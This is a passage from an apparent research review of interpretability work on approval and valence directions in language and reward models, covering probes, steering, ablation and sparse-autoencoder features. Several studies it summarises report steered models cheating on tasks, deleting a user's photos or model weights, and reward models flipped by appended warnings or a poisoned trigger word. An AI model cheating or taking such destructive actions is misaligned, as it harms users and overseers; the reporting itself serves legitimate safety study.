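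The depth difference may also depend on how Venkatesh defined the peak, which is the layer with the "maximum" change in score. Bad news should lower the score. Suppose patching it in changes the score by −1 at an early layer, −4 at a middle layer and −9 at a late layer. The late layer has the largest effect, but −1 is the largest number. An analysis that picked the largest number would place the peak for bad news early even if the model processed good and bad news at the same depth. The paper's definitions don't make clear whether Venkatesh picked the largest number or the largest effect.

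Steering by adding the good-news direction raised the scores of 92 to 100 per cent of neutral prompts, but adding the bad-news direction had the opposite of the expected effect in the Llama model and a weak effect in the Qwen models. Venkatesh did not compare either direction with random ones.

### One outcome with different wordings and histories

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more carefully what a valence direction represents. A language model makes 15 moves through an 11-by-11 maze described in text. At a fixed point, an unavoidable wind carries it to a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. In half the games, a message announces the destination three steps ahead. Each announced game has an unannounced twin with the same wind. The experimenters subtracted the average activation after bad outcomes from the average after good ones to get a direction,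 then tested it on mazes they had not used to find it.

The tests are borrowed from psychology, where researchers face a similar problem with questionnaires. *Convergent validity* means that different ways of measuring the same thing agree. A valence direction should give similar readings whether the game reports the result as "+15" or in a sentence about adding fifteen points. *Discriminant validity* means that the measurement isn't affected by things that are irrelevant under the proposed interpretation. If the direction represents how good the outcome was, its reading shouldn't depend on whether an announcement came first.

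Li and colleagues measured how well the direction told good outcomes from bad with AUC, where 0.5 is chance. They then calculated how much of the above-chance signal survived a change of wording or history:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{AUC after the change} - 0.5}{\text{AUC before the change} - 0.5}.$$

| Model | AUC, number to number | Number to sentence | Share kept | AUC, announced to announced | Announced to unannounced | Share kept |
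|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.61 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The direction transferred well from numbers to sentences, although only GPT-oss-20B had a strong signal to begin with. Transfer from sentences to numbers was less reliable, keeping between 0.37 and 0.88 of the signal. Changing the history reduced transfer much more, even though the model had just read the same numerical result in both cases.

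To find the source of this dependence, the researchers replayed recorded games and edited a single sentence. In one pair of Qwen3-4B games, the reading for the good outcome was 16.5 units higher than for the bad one. Swapping the two announcements changed the difference to −5.1, while swapping the reports of where the wind had landed reduced it to 14.9. On average, swapping announcements removed 109 per cent of the difference, slightly reversing it, and swapping landing reports removed 18 per cent. The landing reports gave only coordinates, so they were bound to matter less than a message naming the tile. The comparison with explicit scores is better evidence that history matters.

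This counts against reading the direction as the value of the outcome alone. The direction could still represent some kind of valence, since expected and surprising rewards may feel different to a person too. But anyone who interprets it this way has to state in advance whether expectation is part of what it measures. What an approval direction measures should also be specified in advance. It should still detect approval when "great" is replaced with "excellent", and changing pink to blue should not affect it.

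### Steering and removal before and after reward training

Li and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-4B used the direction when choosing moves. A bad announcement changed about 41 per cent of the moves before the wind, and a good one about 24 per cent. Adding the direction at the strength a bad announcement naturally produces changed 3.8 per cent of moves, while none of eight random directions changed more than 1 per cent. At six times that strength, the direction changed about half the moves, while random directions changed 3 to 4 per cent.

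The model's move after a good announcement differed from its move after a bad one 31.3 per cent of the time. Removing the direction at one layer only lowered this to 30.3 per cent. The announcement's effect therefore barely depended on the direction at that layer, even though the direction could steer the model.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning to earn points in mazes. The method came from *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, which had reported that such training makes use of an existing internal estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. They found a new direction in the trained model and repeated the tests:

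| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| moves changed by adding the direction | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| moves changed by adding a random direction | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| cut in the announcement's effect, removal at one layer | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| cut in the announcement's effect, removal at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% |
| signal kept when the history changes | 0.24 | 0.40 |

After training, the model relied more on the direction, even though steering changed fewer of its moves. Its moves were harder to change because it played more predictably. The announcement's total effect shrank by about half, which accounts for part of the rise to 19.3 per cent. But in absolute terms, removing the direction at three layers had about five times its earlier effect, and this exceeded the effect of random directions.

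These results come from one training run. Removal covered at most three layers at the current word, so the model could have recovered the announcement from other layers or words. The training also taught the model to earn rewards, not to score text as a reward model does. Still, an approval direction that has little influence in a language model could become important once training rewards its use, so experimenters should repeat the removal tests on the finished reward model.

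### Random directions as a control

Most of these studies compare their direction with random ones, which are often a weak baseline. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction captures on average only $1/d$ of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes very little. A direction estimated from real text usually captures more.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured how much this matters. They found eight emotion directions in two Qwen2.5 models and removed the seven-dimensional space that the directions span. They then scaled down each removal until it changed the activations by as much as removing a random seven-dimensional space. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost when classifying tweets as positive or negative:

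| Removed | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| whole emotion space | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| random space | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| emotion space, scaled to match the random one | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Most of the apparent advantage over random removal disappeared. On film-review sentences, the remaining advantage was about 0.6 points, and none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Steering also depended on how Khan and colleagues built the direction. The raw valence direction moved the output less than the strongest of 50 random directions, but more than all 50 once they removed patterns common in neutral text.

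Radwan (2026) reports much larger effects in *Nine Emotion Centroids*. He averaged a model's activations over about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then took the direction along which the nine averages differ most. Removing this direction at every layer cut sentiment accuracy by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points.

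Radwan measured accuracy with a separate classifier trained on the unaltered activations. Removing the valence direction may have deprived that classifier of information it uses without changing the language model's own answers. The steering results make this a serious possibility. Steering along the direction influenced generated text in Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen and Gemma models, even though removal had its largest measured effect in a Qwen model. Radwan's random directions also had the same length as the valence direction, but removing them may not change the activations by the same amount.

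### Emotions, situations and targets

Steering along a direction can have a larger effect than every random control even if the direction represents something other than its label. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that steering along them changes behaviour. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that these directions may instead track situations that people describe in emotional language. The "desperate" direction, for example, would then represent running out of options, which its label only partly describes.

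In support, Peiris notes that steering the model towards desperation made it cheat on tasks more often, though its writing showed no sign of desperation. Steering it away from calm also increased cheating, but its writing became visibly agitated. In Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, a "paranoia" direction and a "perfectionist" direction had the same restraining effect on destructive actions, though only paranoia is an emotion. Both directions may put the model in a situation that calls for care. The evidence fits either account, and Peiris proposes applying emotion directions to recorded cases of concealment, where the two accounts make different predictions.

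Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, had the same difficulty separating pain from negative valence. They built a pain direction in 25 models by contrasting painful situations with a mixture of controls that included fear and anger. Its average cosine similarity with a general negative-emotion direction was 0.21. When they built both directions by contrast with neutral text, the similarity rose to 0.77. The first method subtracts the negativity that pain shares with the controls, so the low figure is weak evidence that the models represent pain and negativity separately.

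One of their controls tests the distinction between a judgement and its target more directly. They took conversations in which a user insults the model and turned the insults on the user, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The pain reading's rise above neutral conversations shrank by about half, while the fear and negative-emotion readings fell much less. Since most of the words stayed the same, the pain direction must partly reflect whom the insult targets. A clean approval signal would also have to carry the same judgement whatever its target.

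When Tagliabue and colleagues steered three Qwen models along the pain direction, the models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with at most 5 per cent without steering. Steering along random directions or a fear direction of the same length had far smaller effects.

### Valence attached to one of two places

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tests whether valence can become attached to a particular topic. A model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and writes short passages about each. In the strictest version, it writes all the passages without steering. The experimenters then run the text through the model again, adding a positive or negative valence direction only while it processes the passages about one zone. Finally, they switch steering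 off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

The text is the same in every condition, so any difference must come from the activations the model has stored for the earlier passages. In five of the seven models, positive steering shifted the choice towards the steered zone and negative steering shifted it away. The effect reversed when the question asked which zone to avoid, which a general tendency to name the steered zone would not explain. Averaged over the two questions, with the sign flipped for the second, the valence direction's effect was larger than that of any of 24 random directions in all seven models. In the five models with a clear effect, it was also larger than the effects of directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow.

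Valence seems to attach to the zone itself. Steering the passages that described visits by someone called Maya moved the model's own choice of zone about as much as steering the passages about its own visits, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. The model also predicted that a person who had visited neither zone would prefer the positively steered one.

Berg and Kaiser then compared training stages of one model, OLMo-2-32B. The valence direction was almost the same at every stage, but it had almost no effect on choice in the base model, and its effect grew mainly during direct preference optimisation. This method trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the same kind of data that response-scoring models learn from. Preference data may therefore teach a model to act on a distinction it already represents. This would fit Huo and colleagues' finding that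 probes could detect most response qualities before reward training.

This experiment comes closest to testing separation, since one direction changes the preference for whichever zone the experimenter picks. But the experimenter adds the valence, so the result doesn't show that the model uses this direction when a text praises one zone and criticises the other.

### Swapping approval between two topics

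The equivalent experiment for a reward model would swap approval signals that the model itself produced. For example, a response-scoring model could receive a prompt that quotes the review "Pink was great. Blue was awful." and asks which colour the reviewer liked. Let $m$ be the model's score for "Pink" minus its score for "Blue".

1. Find an approval direction $v$ in a middle layer, using reviews of other topics, chosen with the same precautions as for an approval probe.
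2. Run the colour prompt and record $a_p = v^{\top}h_p$ at the end of the sentence about pink and $a_b = v^{\top}h_b$ at the end of the one about blue. These models read from left to right, so the activation at the word "pink" can't yet reflect "great".
3. Exchange the two readings and leave the rest of each activation alone:

$$h_p' = h_p + (a_b-a_p)\,v, \qquad h_b' = h_b + (a_p-a_b)\,v.$$

4. Measure the new margin, $m_{\text{swap}}$. Separately, swap the words "great" and "awful" in the original text and measure $m_{\text{text}}$. The share of the text's effect that the internal swap reproduces is

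$$F = \frac{m - m_{\text{swap}}}{m - m_{\text{text}}}.$$

If the original margin is 4, editing the text changes it to −4, and the internal swap changes it to −3, then $F$ is 7/8. A value near 1 means the score follows the approval signal, and a value near 0 means it doesn't.

The small feedback-reading networks from the first section show why this can detect what a probe misses. Suppose each network processes the two sentences separately and adds up the resulting colour weights:

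| Network | Weights before the swap | Weights after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| factored | pink 1, blue −1 | pink −1, blue 1 |
| lookup | pink 1, blue −1 | pink 1, blue −1 |

In the factored network, the swap turns praise of pink into criticism of pink, and criticism of blue into praise of blue. In the lookup network, changing the pink sentence lowers both weights by 1 and changing the blue sentence raises both by 1, so the two weights end up unchanged.

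Several controls would make a positive result convincing. Moving the activations the same distance along random directions, or along directions for unrelated properties, should have little effect. If the review praises both colours equally, the swap should change almost nothing. If the prompt asks which colour the reviewer disliked, the margin should move the other way. A topic probe at a later layer should still identify the colours correctly. Setting both readings to their average would test whether the model relies on them. If it does, the preference should shrink to whatever fixed bonus the model gives one colour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for patching reward models, already reports effects in units of reward.

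A failed swap would be harder to interpret, because the model may store the approval signal at a layer or position that the swap missed. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) found that a model can store the link between a label and a sentiment in unexpected places. In a task where the model had to match a review to a labelled option, copying activations from one prompt to another at the last part of the word "Negative" and the space after it almost completely changed which label the model used, although that text was identical in both prompts. The experimenter should therefore repeat the swap over several layers and over every position from the evaluative word to the end of the sentence before concluding that the model has no separate approval signal.

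The same swap applies to a model that reads feedback, and the experimenter can read the result directly from the weights for pink and blue. This version should include comments such as "You should have gone left". For these comments, swapping the two approval signals should make the model prefer the route the agent took.

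## Decompositions of the reward score

The last step of a response-scoring model is simple enough to write out in full. The reward head multiplies each number in the final activation $h$ by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$r = w^{\top}h + b.$$

The network before the reward model's head is large and nonlinear, but the head only adds up contributions from its inputs. A researcher can therefore split a score into parts and check whether each part depends on the topic, the evaluation or a combination of the two.

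### Splitting the score by layer and by feature

Engineers build these models from transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. A layer does this twice. An attention step brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward step then processes each word's total separately. Let $h_0$ be the starting total at the last word, and let $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ be what the two steps of layer $\ell$ add to it. Then

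$$r = w^{\top}h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\left(w^{\top}a_\ell + w^{\top}m_\ell\right) + b.$$

Llama-style models rescale the running total to a standard size before applying the head, so this sum is exact only after each part is rescaled by the same factor. That factor differs between responses.

A sparse autoencoder gives a finer split. It rewrites the activation as $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + c$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, and $c$ is a constant. Substituting this into the head gives

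$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^{\top}d_i) + w^{\top}c + b.$$

Each feature contributes its activation times $w^{\top}d_i$ to the reward score. The decomposition is approximate because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activation perfectly. It also assumes a dictionary trained on the final activation. For a dictionary from a middle layer, $w^{\top}d_i$ covers only the feature's direct path to the head and leaves out its effects through later layers.

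### What a sum can't combine

Suppose the final activation held one set of features for the question and another for the answer, with nothing that depended on both. The score would be a question term plus an answer term, so that

$$r(\text{love, best}) + r(\text{cruelty, worst}) = r(\text{love, worst}) + r(\text{cruelty, best}).$$

If a good answer should score 1 and a bad one −1, the left side should equal 2 and the right side −2. The head can't produce those scores from separate question and answer features, for the same reason that the robot-game network needed a hidden layer. An earlier layer has to compute a feature that depends on both, such as "this answer fits the question".

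A response-scoring model that separates topic from approval must therefore combine them before the head. The final activation would contain a feature for the resulting approval, with a large $w^{\top}d$. Topic features could still be present, but their $w^{\top}d$ should be near zero unless the topic itself ought to affect the score.

A pure topic feature with a large $w^{\top}d$ adds a fixed bonus or penalty for mentioning the topic. If a feature for dogs has $w^{\top}d = 0.5$ and an activation of 4 in any response about dogs, each such response gains 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response about dogs would then have an 88 per cent chance of being preferred to a response about something else that otherwise scores the same.

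A model that reads feedback has one set of head weights for each feature of the world. If an internal feature of the model detects only the word "yellow" but has a positive product with the head weights for yellow, it would raise yellow's value at every mention, including "I think Yellow is bad".

### Measurements on two reward models

*reward-lens* applies the split by layer to two open models with 32 layers each. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has a single reward head. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt, so the software uses the average of the 19 directions as a stand-in for $w$. The tests used about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected responses per model, covering helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

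| Measure | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| depth at which half the final score gap appears | 0.90–0.93 | 0.64–0.78 |
| cosine between the "agreement" direction and the head | 0.340 | 0.074 |
| change in score per unit of "agreement" added | +1.002 | +0.0034 |
| mean rank correlation, layer contributions against patching effects | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The first row comes from applying the final head to each layer's running total. In Skywork, the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses reaches half its final size only about nine-tenths of the way through the network. The model may have computed the preference earlier and represented it along a different direction, which this method would miss.

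For the second and third rows, *reward-lens* contrasts responses to find directions for six properties, including agreement, confidence and hedging. A cosine of 0.340 is far higher than a random direction would give in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The change in score adds little to that evidence. For all six properties in Skywork, it is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine. Adding a direction close to the head would produce this pattern, because a linear head makes the change in score proportional to the cosine.

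The labels are also uncertain. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both directions raise Skywork's score, so they may both reflect some more general quality of a good response. In a separate sycophancy test of only two pairs, Skywork strongly penalised the flattering response, which seems inconsistent with a reward for agreement.

The last row compares each layer step's contribution to the score with the effect of patching that step. *reward-lens* used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities, with 64 steps per pair. Four of the six correlations were negative, and neither of the positive ones exceeded 0.125.

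In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the final feed-forward step made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward step changed the score by 30.31 points. *reward-lens* attributes the mismatch to redundancy, in which other parts of the network compensate for a patched late step.

That explanation can't work for the final step, because only the rescaling and the head come after it. If the 5.60 points were a difference between the two responses, swapping the step's output should have changed the score by a comparable amount. Perhaps the step contributed about the same amount to both responses' scores, which wouldn't explain the preference. Or the swap may have missed the last word because the responses differed in length.

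The large effect at the first step is also weak evidence of where the model evaluates a response. Early layers encode which words are present, so replacing their output throughout a response corrupts the input to every later layer. The 30-point change is nearly five times the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness set, which suggests that the replacement disrupted the model's processing more than it transferred a preference.

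### Features found in reward models

*reward-lens* includes the formula for sparse features but leaves the experiment to future work. Other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on reward models. An early attempt in 2024 used a model built from GPT-J, an older open language model, with about 32,000 features in each of six layers. Some features concerned form and manners. Those for web addresses lowered the score, while those for "Thank you" and "No problem" raised it. Adding that exchange to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. The features closest to topic features responded to film titles and famous names, and editing prompts around them had no clear effect.

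Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked specifically for features related to safety. They trained response-scoring models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations three-quarters of the way through. For each feature, they added up its activation at the ends of sentences, once over all preferred responses ($h_i^+$) and once over all rejected ones ($h_i^-$), with the prompt included each time. They ranked features by the size of

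$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is a constant that keeps rarely active features from dominating. GPT-4o then read the texts that activated the top features and rated their relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with the highest rating.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the split into the model. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a general language model, discarded the layers above it, and attached a reward head directly to the feature activations. The score is then exactly

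$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its learned weight. Human comparisons trained the weights and the lower layers, while the autoencoder stayed fixed.

The table sorts some of the published features from both studies. The last column is an interpretation based on the descriptions and example texts.

| Feature, as labelled | Study | Association with approval | Likely type |
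|---|---|---|---|
| data privacy and protection | Shi and colleagues | more active in preferred responses | topic |
| cybercrime and hacking | Shi and colleagues | more active in rejected responses | topic |
| disrespectful language | Shi and colleagues | more active in rejected responses | valence |
| refusal to provide illegal guidance | Shi and colleagues | more active in preferred responses | fusion of a stance and a topic |
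| calculations and programming | Zhang and colleagues | weight +0.00080 | topic |
| derogatory and offensive | Zhang and colleagues | weight −0.00083 | valence |
| harmful actions and advice | Zhang and colleagues | weight −0.00088 | fusion of an evaluation and a topic |

The programming feature is the clearest example of a topic with a fixed bonus. Its weight is nearly as large as the penalty for offensive text, and the head applies it whether the calculation is right or wrong. Much of the bonus may cancel when two answers to the same programming question are compared, because both will usually activate the feature.

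The feature labels are not always reliable. The "derogatory and offensive" feature also activates on advice to live frugally and use aliases. In the safety study, the top-ranked feature is labeled as capturing content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, yet it is more active in *preferred* responses. It may respond to harmful subjects in general, including in refusals that discuss them, which would make it a topic feature with an evaluative label.

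Shi and colleagues' feature selection also makes pure topic features harder to find. Both responses follow the same prompt, and the model processes the prompt first, so a feature that responds only to the prompt's topic has the same activation for both and $s_i = 0$. The filtering is also meant to exclude features with mixed meanings. This procedure is likely to discard topic features that are active in both safe and unsafe responses, which would be the most informative ones about separation.

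Shi and colleagues also tested whether one safety feature affects the score by multiplying its activation by five. This raised the scores of 20 preferred safety responses by 1.04 on average and those of 20 preferred chat responses by 0.02. The increase for safety responses is evidence that the model uses the feature. The result for chat responses mostly confirms that the feature is inactive in ordinary chat, since multiplying an activation of zero doesn't change it.

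Zhang and colleagues' largest model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model almost twice its size. When a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained autoencoder, the score fell to 68.4. A sum of feature activations is therefore enough for a competitive reward model, provided the lower layers combine the relevant information. The autoencoder can also combine some of it, because it keeps only the most active features, about 190 of 65,536, and sets the rest to zero. Whether one feature contributes to the score can therefore depend on the others.

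### Removing unwanted features

A bonus for formatting works like a bonus for a topic, but is easier to study because researchers can remove formatting without changing the words. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of responses that differed only in Markdown, the symbols that mark bold text, lists and headings. They used a public autoencoder trained on the Llama language model to find the ten features that responded most consistently to Markdown, then set those features to zero in six reward models built from Llama.

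They measured accuracy on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. For one Skywork model, they compared this method with subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations:

| Skywork model | Correct answer better formatted | Same formatting | Wrong answer better formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| average difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
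| ten features removed | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |

Across the six models, removing the features raised accuracy in the last column by 7.3 points on average. Sun and colleagues argue that subtraction fails because the average difference mixes formatting with content, which the sparse features keep apart. Judging by the table, another likely cause is that the intervention overshot, since after subtraction the model favours whichever answer has *less* formatting. The researchers subtracted a vector at each of several layers, and because layers add to a running total, the subtractions accumulate. They also subtracted it from plain responses, whereas setting a feature to zero changes nothing where the feature is already inactive. The fall from 74.9 to 54.0 per cent shows that subtraction damaged judgements of content, but the overshoot could have caused that too. Removing only the component along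 the formatting direction would have been a fairer comparison.

Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. The autoencoder reproduced the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers, because later layers had diverged too far from the original language model. The search therefore couldn't have found features in those later layers, where topic and approval seem most likely to be combined. An autoencoder trained on a language model may miss the features that matter most for this question.

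*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with comparisons that four reward models judge correctly and alters the text, without changing its substance, until the preference flips. One method paraphrases both responses. Another appends "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. A third, used on a deliberately poisoned model, adds a trigger word to the prompt. The paper calls features "unstable" if their activation shifts sharply under these changes.

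The unstable features could be topics or evaluations, since their definition doesn't specify which. The appended warnings are the most relevant case. A warning has negative valence, and a model that reverses its judgement because of one is relying on an evaluative phrase instead of the content. A spurious valence feature would have this effect, but the study doesn't isolate a single feature responsible for it.

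A classifier trained on sparse features from layer 12 of a Llama-based Skywork model told paraphrased pairs from originals 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent for one trained on raw activations. An autoencoder computes the sparse features from the raw activations, so they can't contain any extra information. Both classifiers used averages over all the words in a response, but the autoencoder sets weak activations to zero before they are averaged, which probably helps because strong activations on a few words are less likely to get lost. GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases, so the classifier may also be partly detecting GPT-4o's style.

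Correcting the scores was harder. In the same model, suppressing the most affected features restored the correct preference in 29.5 per cent of paraphrased harmlessness comparisons, but it also cut accuracy on unaltered comparisons from 100 to 85.8 per cent. A learned correction based on all the features did much better against appended phrases, restoring 81.3 per cent of preferences while keeping 96.1 per cent accuracy on unaltered text.

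### Features of the training data

Some studies use sparse features to predict or describe human preferences without explaining an existing reward model. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) took features from general language models and chose 128 that were more often active for preferred responses and 128 more often active for rejected ones. It measured how far each activation extended along the directions of those 256 features and trained a small nonlinear network to turn the measurements into a score.

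| Input to the small network | Safety comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Truthfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Liu and colleagues select features only by how often they are active, and random directions do almost as well as the selected ones. The activations evidently carry so much information about preference that most sets of 256 measurements capture it. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the selected features correspond to topics, evaluations or anything else a person could name.

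Verhoeven and colleagues used an autoencoder to describe which comparisons their small reward models had to memorise. They measured memorisation as the probability that a model judged a pair correctly when the pair was in its training data, minus the probability when it wasn't. The autoencoder had only 32 features. Its input was the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, as represented by the language model before reward training. A topic common to both responses largely cancels in that difference, so a topic feature can appear only when the responses discuss different topics.

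In one dataset, the models easily generalised to pairs where the preferred response was long, neutral and compliant, but had to memorise pairs where people had preferred a very short answer. Pairs between these two groups often involved responses that took a side on a political controversy, combining a topic and a stance on which people disagree. In the other dataset, topic itself helped distinguish the groups. Verhoeven and colleagues describe these as associations, not causes.

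The choice of texts can also create apparent features, as Nagilla and colleagues found with their reward-sorted solutions.

### Why a dictionary can fuse or split variables

A feature such as "refusal to provide illegal guidance" looks like evidence that a model doesn't separate stance from topic. It could equally be a product of how autoencoders work. Suppose a layer represents each of the four colour comments as the sum of two vectors, one for the colour and one for the evaluation, all of length 1 and at right angles. The network has separate variables, but two different dictionaries reproduce its activations perfectly:

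| | Separate dictionary | Fused dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| features | pink, blue, praise, criticism | praise of pink, criticism of pink, praise of blue, criticism of blue |
| active features per comment | 2 | 1 |
| total activation per comment | 2 | 1.41 |

Autoencoder training favours sparse descriptions by penalising total activation or limiting how many features can be active at once. Both methods favour the fused dictionary, even though the network stores colour and evaluation separately.

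The size of the dictionary also affects whether its features are separate or fused. With 1,000 topics, the separate dictionary needs 1,002 features and the fused one 2,000. A dictionary with many thousands of features has room for fused versions of common topics and may still use separate features for rare ones. Its features would then be a mix of "praise of X", plain topics and plain praise, even though the network treats every topic the same way.

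The opposite error is possible with a lookup network, which has no approval variable. With two colours, a dictionary of pure colour and evaluation features can still account for 75 per cent of the squared length of each activation. In general, for $T$ topics, the share is

$$\frac{T+1}{2T},$$

which is 55 per cent for ten topics. The part left over records which evaluation goes with which topic. A researcher who looked only at the dictionary would see clean, separate features, while the information that makes the network a lookup table would be in the reconstruction error.

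This error is not always negligible. When Sun and colleagues replaced activations in the first ten layers with their reconstructions, the reward changed by 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer, and the error grew sharply in later layers.

A researcher can still use fused features to test whether the underlying variables are separate. The researcher subtracts the direction for "criticism of pink" from the one for "praise of pink", does the same for blue, and compares the two differences. Their cosine is 1 in the separate network, where both equal the direction from criticism to praise, and 0 in the lookup network, where they involve different units. The test uses the labels only to identify which features to compare. It would need many topics, and a check that removing the shared difference changes the score in the same way for each.

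*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models and turned to work that it can test on practical tasks with current ones. Testing for separation requires reliable directions for approval and for a modest set of topics, and a reconstruction accurate enough to include how the reward model combines them, but it doesn't require a complete explanation of the model.

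## Models built or trained with a known answer

Nobody knows whether a real reward model separates topic from approval. An approval probe trained on one topic may fail on another because the model has no separate approval signal, or because the experimenter probed the wrong layer. It may succeed because the model has such a signal, or because almost any network would pass the test. To check the test, experimenters need to run it on networks whose structure they already know, including some that separate topic from approval, which should pass, and some that mix the two, which should fail.

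Suppose a test passes 90 per cent of separated networks. If it also passes 60 per cent of entangled ones, the odds that a new network is separated are only 1.5 times as high after a pass as before the test. If it passes 5 per cent of entangled ones, they are 18 times as high.

Researchers have planted false links between topic and approval in training data, tuned models on feedback they knew exactly, and built reward models with separate components. In each case they know something in advance, but rarely the model's full internal structure.

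### A planted link between ambiance and praise

The closest published example of a planted topic confound uses restaurant reviews from CEBaB, a dataset Abraham and colleagues released in 2022. People edited real reviews to change one aspect of the visit, such as the food, service, noise or ambiance, and left the rest alone. Raters labelled the sentiment towards each aspect and towards the restaurant overall. The edited pairs make it possible to measure how much a classifier's output changes when, for example, only the service gets worse. Abraham and colleagues compared explanation methods by how well each estimated these changes. The pairs also suit tests of whether a model separates topic from approval, because turning praise of the food into criticism changes the approval but keeps the topic.

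Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, turned these reviews into a confound by sorting them on two properties:

| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| mentions ambiance | training | test |
| doesn't mention ambiance | test | training |

They fine-tuned general language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,019 of the training reviews to output each review's sentiment as a number from 0 to 4. They then measured reliance on the topic as the share of 4,279 test reviews where the model's rating followed the ambiance rule. The task is much like that of a feedback-reading model, which also has to detect whether a writer approves, although the fine-tuned models are not reward models.

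Every test review breaks the rule, so this measure counts some ordinary mistakes as reliance on the rule. For example, a model that misreads a sarcastic complaint about the ambiance as praise appears to follow the rule. Running the same test on a model trained on unfiltered reviews would show how much of the figure to subtract for such mistakes.

The planted link is also perfect, so the ambiance rule and a proper reading of the review both get every training example right. Because the data don't favour either one, a network may never learn the rule. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which training failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, and anyone who plants a confound needs a similar check.

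They mainly asked whether consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs for related inputs, changes habits of this kind. It had no systematic effect on reliance on the ambiance rule. Reliance fell in half of 173 runs, and methods that retrain a model on its own answers changed it by less than 4 percentage points on average.

All of these measurements are of outputs, so they establish how the models behave but not how they represent the rule. A model might keep an approval signal that mentions of ambiance don't affect, and add a bonus for ambiance just before the output. Or its approval signal might itself rise whenever a review mentions ambiance. Only the second is entanglement in the sense used here.

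### A known training signal

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* uses a reward that the researchers knew exactly. They tuned three small language models with reinforcement learning to continue film reviews, and rewarded each text by adding up its words' scores in the VADER sentiment dictionary, which run from −4 to 4. They divided the total by 5 and limited the result to between −10 and 10. They then tested whether a probe on the tuned models' activations could recover the dictionary's scores.

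The probe did not learn from the scores themselves. The researchers made sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured how far the activations for "great" and "awful" lay from those for "okay", and gave the distance a plus sign for the good word and a minus sign for the bad one. A linear regression learned to predict these signed distances from five layers that tuning had changed most. The table compares its predictions with the dictionary:

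| Model | Rank correlation with the dictionary | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

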